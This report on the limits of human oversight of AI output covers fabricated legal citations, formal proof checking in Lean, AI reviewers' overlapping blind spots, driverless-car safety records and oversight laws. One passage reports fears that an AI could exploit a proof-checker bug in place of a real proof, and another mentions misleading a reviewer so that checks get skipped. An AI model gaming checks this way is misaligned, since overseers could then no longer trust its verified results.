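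Lawyers can check citations quickly. At three minutes each, looking up 20 cases takes an hour. In a dispute described in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over fictitious citations in three filings. If the hour were worth $400 to the lawyer and $10,000 were the whole penalty, skipping the check would save money on average as long as the chance of being penalized was below 4%. But the judge also barred the lawyer from the case, and a damaged reputation can cost far more than $10,000, so most lawyers should check even when the chance of a penalty is much lower. Still, lawyers will be more tempted to skip the check as AI invents fewer cases.

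Checking with another AI tool does not fully solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found false or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools, though newer versions may do better.

More than 2,000 cases prove that some lawyers submit AI text without doing the easiest available check, even though they are professionally bound to verify what they file, but not that this is common. Courts handle millions of filings, and Charlotin himself says "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

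One also cannot infer from courts how often such errors go unnoticed elsewhere, because in a lawsuit the opponent gains from exposing a false citation. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) mentions a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. With that much money at stake, the other side had a strong reason to look up the ruling, and few readers of a business report or a software manual have a comparable reason to check what they read.

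### A report nobody had checked

Deloitte's refund to the Australian government shows what can happen when there is no opposing party to check a document. The consulting firm charged about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system used to enforce the conditions for welfare payments. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used generative AI, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed.

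It is hard to believe that Deloitte lacked the capacity to check the references. Looking up 150 of them at five minutes each would take less than two working days, a tiny part of the project's budget. Deloitte evidently did not expect anyone to check, and at first it was right, since its client published the report with the errors in it.

The refund partly supports the claim that unchecked work is worth less. But the buyer demanded money back only after an outsider had checked the work for free. A firm that doesn't expect an outsider to check its work can charge as much for unverified work as for verified work.

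### More papers than referees can read

Scientific conferences and journals rely on referees, who are usually unpaid and have their own research to do. In November 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition. The previous two editions had drawn about 800 each. If the same referees spend the same total time reviewing, each paper gets roughly half as much attention. That is a serious loss in a field where a paper's value often rests on a long proof that one wrong step can invalidate.

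The conference had already changed its rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, with their authors named, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and referees may both use AI.

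The limit of five reduces the referees' load directly, but only where authors would have sent more, and submissions doubled despite it. Publishing the names gives researchers a reason not to submit careless papers, because colleagues will see who sent them. The video moves some of the work back to authors. An author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, but one who only generated it must learn it first. The video tests only the author's understanding, since a sincere author can clearly explain a proof that is wrong.

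Moderators at the preprint server arXiv have less to check, since they screen papers without refereeing them. The limit of two submissions a month allows 24 papers a year, more than most researchers write, so it mainly affects people who produce papers in bulk. The server also requires some computer science papers to be peer reviewed first, which leaves part of the checking to journals and conferences.

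Both institutions are plainly short of review capacity, but weak incentives help create the shortage, as they do in open-source software. An author gains from every accepted paper and loses almost nothing when referees spend hours on the rejected ones. More referees would help for a while, but if another paper takes an author almost no effort, submissions can grow to fill the new capacity. Rules that make authors do more of the checking themselves avoid this problem.

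### Hypotheses that wait for an experiment

Checking a hypothesis in laboratory science often takes more testing than reading. An AI may propose a hypothesis in seconds that takes a researcher months to test. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

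This is some of the better evidence that checking limits how much AI output people use. The scientists appear to have let untested ideas pile up instead of treating them as established, so the shortage of checking led to a backlog rather than undetected errors. Their incentives encourage this, because publishing a false result can embarrass them, while setting an untested idea aside does no harm.

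But human attention is only one of the scarce inputs here. Experiments also need equipment, materials, patients and money, so another expert reading hypotheses all day would not shorten the queue of untested hypotheses much, except by discarding weak ones sooner.

The survey also recorded impressions rather than counts. A longer list of ideas is not necessarily a bad sign. A scientist who can test ten hypotheses a year may do better by choosing them from a hundred than from twenty, even though ninety remain untested. Whether AI has helped depends on how many of the ten turn out to be right and important, which a survey about backlogs cannot measure.

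## Proofs, AI reviewers and safety records in place of human inspection

Courts, conferences and software projects are short of human reviewers, but people may not have to do all the checking. Mathematicians accept some proofs that nobody has read in full, AI agents comment on other agents' code, and passengers ride in driverless cars whose individual decisions nobody reviews. If such methods worked for every kind of output, the shortage of reviewers would hardly matter.

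### How a short program can certify a long proof

Formal verification means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a program or argument meets a written specification. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof covers every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

The square of an even number is even, and the proof is short. An even number is twice some whole number k, so its square is 4k², which is twice the whole number 2k². In a formal proof, each step must follow from a stated rule, such as the definition of "even". The proof checker compares every step with the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. It can do this without information about how anyone found the proof. The same short program can check a proof with five steps or a million, though the longer proof takes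 more time.

Lean, a popular language for formal proofs, checks each proof with a program called the kernel. Users have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models. If a model invents an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the theorem's first proof ran to 129 pages and took months to check. Claude wrote a 13-million-line version in Lean in 11 days. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge made it with Claude and that written versions exceeded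 250,000 pages. A referee reading ten pages every working day would need about a century to read that many.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how the Lean community certified the proof in a day. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. People had to judge whether that formal statement was right, but experts had done so before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

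The community used several checkers because a kernel can itself contain bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. For two of the checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is smaller, because formal proofs show that neither will ever pass an invalid argument, provided that set theory itself is sound.

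Checking a proof does not explain it. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years. Someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the checkers today. Mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere need to understand them, and the human attention this requires is still scarce.

### From theorems to software

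The best-known formally verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can do). It has about 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try billions of inputs and still miss the one an attacker would use. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would run without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes.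 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the work took a few weeks.

Some of the libraries had bugs, which Claude had to patch before it could prove anything. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

The two projects proved different things, so the few weeks spent on 123 libraries can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years spent on one kernel. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what a detailed specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that certain programs do not fail in certain ways. An image library that turned every picture upside down could still pass. Claude's proofs also assume a single-threaded program and a simplified model of Linux and the processor.

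The project was therefore cheap partly because AI wrote the proofs and partly because the specification was easy. It was easy because nobody wants a library to crash and the fuzz tests already defined which programs to examine. A project with a more demanding specification can also be cheap if someone has already written the specification. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression tool, follows its published standard.

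Human experts still work more slowly. Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops seL4's proofs, announced in August 2026 that it had completed the security proofs for one type of processor. It had announced the proof that seL4 works correctly on that processor more than two years earlier, in April 2024.

### What a proof leaves for people to check

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts payments by date, with a proof that the output is always in date order. A program that deletes every payment would satisfy this specification, since an empty list is never out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same payments as the input. The proof checker cannot detect this omission because the proof itself is correct.

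Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case in which researchers gave an AI system the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" to translate into Lean. The correct value is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

Such mistakes seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that AI had written. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in the problem because they work for a company that sells formal verification, but the figures come from other researchers.

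AI can also misdescribe the program itself. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of data on several servers, it essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a well-known paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Anthropic's library project avoided this risk by proving properties of the compiled programs directly.

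Even in mathematics, "checked in Lean" does not always mean that a paper's main theorem has been checked. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, around 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. But theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage saying that in about 38 of 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

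Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formal verification" to mean many different things. A buyer should therefore ask which property the proof establishes and which version of the program it covers.

The human time a proof saves depends on how much easier the specification is to check than the work. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to vet a short statement instead of 17 million lines. A tax program's specification would have to include the tax rules, so checking it might take almost as long as checking the program. Nobody knows how to write a specification that all good hiring plans and no bad ones would meet.

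### How many errors AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can comment on a paper or a program much as a colleague would, without needing a formal specification. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools.

| System | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
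|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. In one paper, for example, he had removed the details of preregistration (researchers' advance commitment to their methods) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

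A review that costs 30 cents and finds 71% of the errors is worth having. But Litvak did not measure how many comments reported an error where there was none. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and roughly seven of them concerned planted errors. Some of the others may have identified real flaws in the original papers, and some were probably wrong.

Pooling comments from several systems makes this problem worse. The 11 systems and settings that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. A person who spent two minutes on each would need about 12 hours per paper. Unless another program can remove the duplicates and false alarms, human review will be limited by the time it takes to read the comments rather than the papers.

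The benchmark also has weaknesses. Litvak used an AI judge to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the matches. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. If real papers contain more omissions, the systems would catch a smaller share of the errors.

### When checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 10%. If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%. Each reviewer's own miss rate is the same in all three cases, so a company that multiplies the two rates could let through five times as many errors as it expects.

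More reviewers help only with errors that at least one of them can detect. Ten independent reviewers would together miss one error in ten million. But if 5% of errors are omissions that no AI system notices, at least 5% will go undetected however many reviewers the company adds.

In Litvak's results, the five systems in the table jointly missed at least seven of the 100 errors, meaning that no system caught them. They would have missed about two if their mistakes had been independent, and 29 if their mistakes had overlapped as much as possible. Using different products therefore helps, though probably less than if the products made independent mistakes. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors.

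These figures offer some evidence on the penalty that Catalini and colleagues assumed for AI checking AI, but they do not measure it. Litvak tested whether reviewers share blind spots with each other, but the penalty also depends on whether a reviewer shares them with the AI that produced the work. Litvak also planted his errors on purpose, and a model may be worse at finding mistakes that a similar model made unintentionally. Shared instructions can also cause correlated errors. Lijo misled a reviewer about the error rate, and every copy given the same information would have had the same reason to skip checks.

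An organisation can measure the overlap in what the two reviewers miss by giving both the same seeded errors and counting those that neither catches. It should base the seeded errors on mistakes the producing model has made, since invented ones may be easier to find.

### AI reviewers in software projects

Studies of AI code reviewers mostly measure what happens to the code, which shows less about accuracy than a test with planted errors would. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests on which only AI agents had commented, and 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had.

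Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame poor comments. In 60% of the abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, at most 30% of the comments concerned a significant problem. However, they identified these comments using keywords and did not analyse the comments on merged pull requests in the same way. They therefore cannot show that poor comments led projects to abandon the code. Perhaps maintainers had no interest in these changes, and so neither commented on them nor merged them.

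One analysis suggests that programmers find AI reviewers' comments less useful than those from people. They acted on 60% of comments from people but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects and found that reviews involving AI agents often led to faster decisions, but not to better review quality.

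AI reviewers can still be valuable as a second check. In the retrospective test mentioned earlier, Anthropic's reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. The company's existing checks had missed those bugs, so the AI evidently catches some that the engineers miss.

### Safety records instead of inspection

Nobody approves each turn a driverless taxi makes, so its passengers rely on the crash record of such cars. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's own analysis, in which its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the distance as 271 million miles. A reduction of 841 crashes, or 82%, implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human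 drivers would have had about 1,026.

An independent study also favours Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, examined about 50 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) cautions that crash data is much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Any resulting errors could change the exact percentage, but they would have to be very large to erase a threefold difference.

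A record like this replaces millions of separate judgements about whether the car drove well. It can also capture errors that an inspector would miss, because a crash counts whatever caused it. But it provides little evidence about very rare events. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one before the company could be 95% confident that their rate was lower.

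An average can also hide situations in which a system is more dangerous than people. If the risk for human drivers were the same on every mile, Waymo's cars could have twice as many injury crashes as human drivers on 5% of their miles, about 92% fewer on the rest, and still have about 82% fewer overall.

Injury figures leave out mistakes that hurt nobody. If a driverless car ran a red light at an empty crossing, the 82% figure would stay the same, although the next such mistake might kill someone. A useful safety record therefore needs to include near misses, and somebody has to investigate them. Cars running the same software may also all fail in the same situation, whereas human drivers misread road signs for different reasons. A software update can fix such a fault in every car at once or introduce a new one, and it makes the miles driven with older versions weaker evidence of how safe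 the cars are now.

Someone also has to accept the risk before a safety record exists. Developers of driverless cars initially put a person behind the wheel who could take over. This again relies on a human monitor, with the limits Bainbridge described, but only until the company has enough evidence to remove the driver.

### Work that still needs a person

Formal verification works best for mathematics and for software properties that people can state briefly, such as never crashing or following a published file format. AI reviewers suit papers, legal briefs and code whose errors are visible in the text, if someone sorts out false alarms and looks for omissions. Safety records suit frequent, similar tasks like driving, where failures show up quickly and society can tolerate a few of them.

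A software company could combine these methods in one product, using proofs to rule out memory errors, AI reviewers to look for faults in each change, and incident records to decide how quickly to release changes. Its engineers would then spend their time deciding what the software should do and investigating failures. Their reading speed need not limit how much code the company can safely use.

None of these methods would help much in checking the hiring plan from the earlier example. An AI reviewer could find an arithmetic mistake in it, but there is no specification to prove it against, and the plan's results take a year to appear. A firm that makes one plan a year would need more than three centuries to collect the 352 clean results that the earlier sampling audit required.

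## What laws on human oversight require now

Laws on AI oversight mostly rely on human reviewers rather than on proofs, AI checkers or safety records, but they differ in how much they demand of those reviewers. A law can require that a reviewer exists, that the reviewer is competent, or that the review is effective, meaning that it catches enough errors. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans. If the law only requires a reviewer, the hospital can have a clerk approve the AI's readings. If the law requires competence, the reviewer must be a radiologist who is free to overrule the AI. If it requires effectiveness, the hospital must also show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologist catches.

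These demands also differ in how hard they are to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a hospital employs a radiologist, but needs something like a study to find out whether the radiologist's review is effective.

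### Rights to a human decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

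A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and arguing that a person made the decision. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities treat a token gesture as no involvement and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have also examined whether human involvement was meaningful. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

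Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different evasion in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA officially hadn't made a decision.

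Under the judgment, the reviewer's actual influence on the decision matters. If a bank's employees see 1,000 applicants with low scores and approve three, the score determines the outcome, but it probably doesn't if they approve 200 after reading payslips. The court set no threshold, and a low number of overrides is ambiguous evidence. As the figures on medical diagnosis showed, a reviewer who often overrules an accurate system can make the results worse.

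Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is a stricter test for human review than before. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets the government do so through regulations. It also allows companies to make more decisions without human review, provided that people can learn of the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

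Colorado's 2024 AI law would require companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to let people appeal an unfavourable outcome, with human review "if technically feasible". Legislators then postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text illustrates an appeal right but is not a reliable guide to what Colorado companies must do today.

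Reviewing appeals takes far fewer people than approving every decision. If a company refuses 1,000 people and 50 appeal, reviewers check only 50 files. But the other 950 may include people who were too busy to appeal or didn't know the AI had made a mistake. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, instead makes companies that operate "high-impact" AI responsible for human supervision of it.

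Under the GDPR and the British Act, a company can avoid the strictest rules by adding a human reviewer, which gives it a reason to use a cheap and hurried one. The EU's AI Act doesn't allow this. According to Arthur Cox, a law firm, the European Commission's draft guidelines say human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants has the same duties whether or not a manager reads the ranking.

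### What the AI Act demands of an overseer

The AI Act's main oversight rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

For an AI system that ranks job applicants, Article 14 would roughly require that the person overseeing it be able to understand what it can and cannot do, for example that it ranks people with career breaks unreliably. They must also be able to notice when the system behaves oddly, interpret its scores correctly, ignore or reverse a ranking, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it safely.

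Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. An on-screen warning might satisfy this, although the experiments described earlier suggest that warnings and training do not stop people from following bad advice. More generally, Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, so the provider is not in breach if an overseer who has every necessary tool overlooks an obvious error.

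The strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because, as with AI reviewers, a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Under the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, the two people may work for the same organisation and may include the person operating the system. This makes the rule easier to follow, but it also makes it harder to keep the two checks independent.

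EU or national lawmakers who consider the two-person check disproportionate can waive it for police, border control, migration and asylum authorities. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Under a separate rule, police who search recorded footage may not rely solely on the system's output for a decision that harms somebody's legal position.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs, generally for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

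Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If a company receives 2,000 applications a day and has one well-trained overseer who works eight hours, the overseer has about 14 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that the overseer lacks "necessary support", but the company could reply that the overseer monitors the system as a whole and need not read every application. Article 14 allows either case-by-case review or monitoring of the whole system, since it only requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. McClune (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the person in the loop "needs a real job". The Act requires that person to have certain powers and qualifications, but it does not guarantee them enough time to do the job.

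The EU has weakened a more general training duty. From 2025, all providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support this knowledge, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, describes this as a shift from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement that overseers be competent, but only for high-risk systems.

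### Most of these duties have not started

Nobody has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the postponements to missing standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities.

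Many systems may stay exempt for longer. The rules will cover a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same tool without meeting Article 14, and its customers will have no duties under Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Providers update AI products often, so the exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. If replacing the underlying language model counts, few tools will stay exempt for long.

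The standards are late too. A harmonised standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

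The standard on human oversight is a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN says it contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is mainly intended for organisations that put AI systems on the market. It may therefore help a provider design a good override function without giving a hospital guidance on how many scans a radiologist can responsibly check in an hour.

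Reading the draft costs at least €105.20, which is a lot for a patient group or a trade union that wants to know what future overseers will have to do. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that standards bodies develop AI standards more transparently, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

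The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Some national authorities have already issued their own guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Whether 14 seconds per application is enough will remain a matter of opinion until a standard, guideline or court ruling settles it.

### Review as an alternative to a label

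Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science. They can leave the label off if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control", as Pinsent Masons quotes the Act, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

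The European Commission (2026) interprets the first condition strictly in guidelines dated 20 July. Reviewers must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must deliberately examine the substance of the text, at a minimum by checking the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval, a review by another AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applies is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. Whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their name and contact details.

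These guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree, but they go further than Article 14 in describing what a reviewer must do. An inspector could ask an editor which facts they checked and in which sources. Even this rule presumably does not require the review to succeed, so a conscientious editor who missed an error would still qualify for the exemption.

The publisher can also label the text instead of reviewing it. If a website publishes 500 AI-written articles a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, it would have to pay for about 167 hours of editing a day, the work of 21 people. A label costs almost nothing. Websites with little reputation to lose will probably choose the label, while newspapers whose readers distrust AI text will have a reason to pay for review. The rule doesn't limit how much AI text anyone publishes.

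A publisher that omits the label without having done the review risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The violation may be hard to prove, because an unreviewed article can look just like a reviewed one. The rule also covers only published text. The Commission's guidelines exclude a consultant's AI-written compliance advice to a client, so a firm that delivered a report with invented references, as Deloitte did in Australia, would not have to label it as long as the report stayed with the client.

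### Doctors and lawyers who must decide for themselves

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

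The law does not require human review before an insurer approves care. An insurer that receives 10,000 requests and lets software approve 9,000 needs professionals to review only the remaining 1,000. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers because the insurer pays for mistaken approvals and so has its own reason to look for them, whereas the patient bears most of the harm from a mistaken denial.

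Lawyers' duty to check their filings long predates AI. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, whoever signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. California has a similar rule, which also binds people without a lawyer. In Connecticut, a signature certifies that the signer has read the document and believes there is good ground to support it. These rules apply whether or not AI wrote the text, so they also cover a lawyer who copies an invented case from a search engine without realising AI was involved.

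In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because AI had fabricated 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief. The court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. A 2024 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association is more flexible and lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. California courts that allow generative AI must also adopt policies requiring staff to take reasonable steps to verify what it produces.

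The duties on lawyers come closest to requiring effective review, because a court can punish lawyers for errors in what they file. But a lawyer who never checks anything will face no penalty if the citations happen to be correct.

| Rule | Must a reviewer exist? | Must the reviewer be competent? | Must the review be effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, or on request under some exceptions | According to regulators' guidelines | No |
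| UK Act of 2025 | On request, if nobody was meaningfully involved before | Not spelled out | No |
| Colorado's 2024 text | On appeal, if technically feasible | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | The system must allow effective oversight, but nobody has to measure it |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Only if the text has no label | Yes | The reviewer must check facts, but may miss errors |
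| California's SB 1120 | For denials, delays and changes | Yes | The reviewer must consider the patient's case, but may misjudge it |
| US lawyers' duties | Yes, the signer | Yes, except for people without a lawyer | Courts can punish errors that somebody finds |

### 1.2 seconds per case

The best-known example of a reviewer who formally satisfied the rules comes from the American insurer Cigna. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. Former employees said that doctors then rejected the mismatched requests in batches without opening the patients' files.

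At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna had the money to hire them, but their time would have been an expense, while each denial saved the company a payment unless the patient appealed.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the program was simple sorting software that helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients could still end up with the bill. The speed of the reviews makes it very unlikely that a doctor considered each patient's circumstances. It does not prove that the denials were wrong, since a program that applies a clear payment rule may be right most of the time.

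Requiring a qualified doctor to sign each denial would have changed nothing here, because qualified doctors did sign. California's SB 1120 would prohibit the practice for decisions on medical necessity, since nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a regulator that relied on the doctors' signatures would have found nothing wrong. The practice came to light through internal documents and former employees.

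### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep the final say, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, because they defer to algorithms and overrule them at the wrong times. He also argues that by offering a safeguard that does not work, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they ought to reject.

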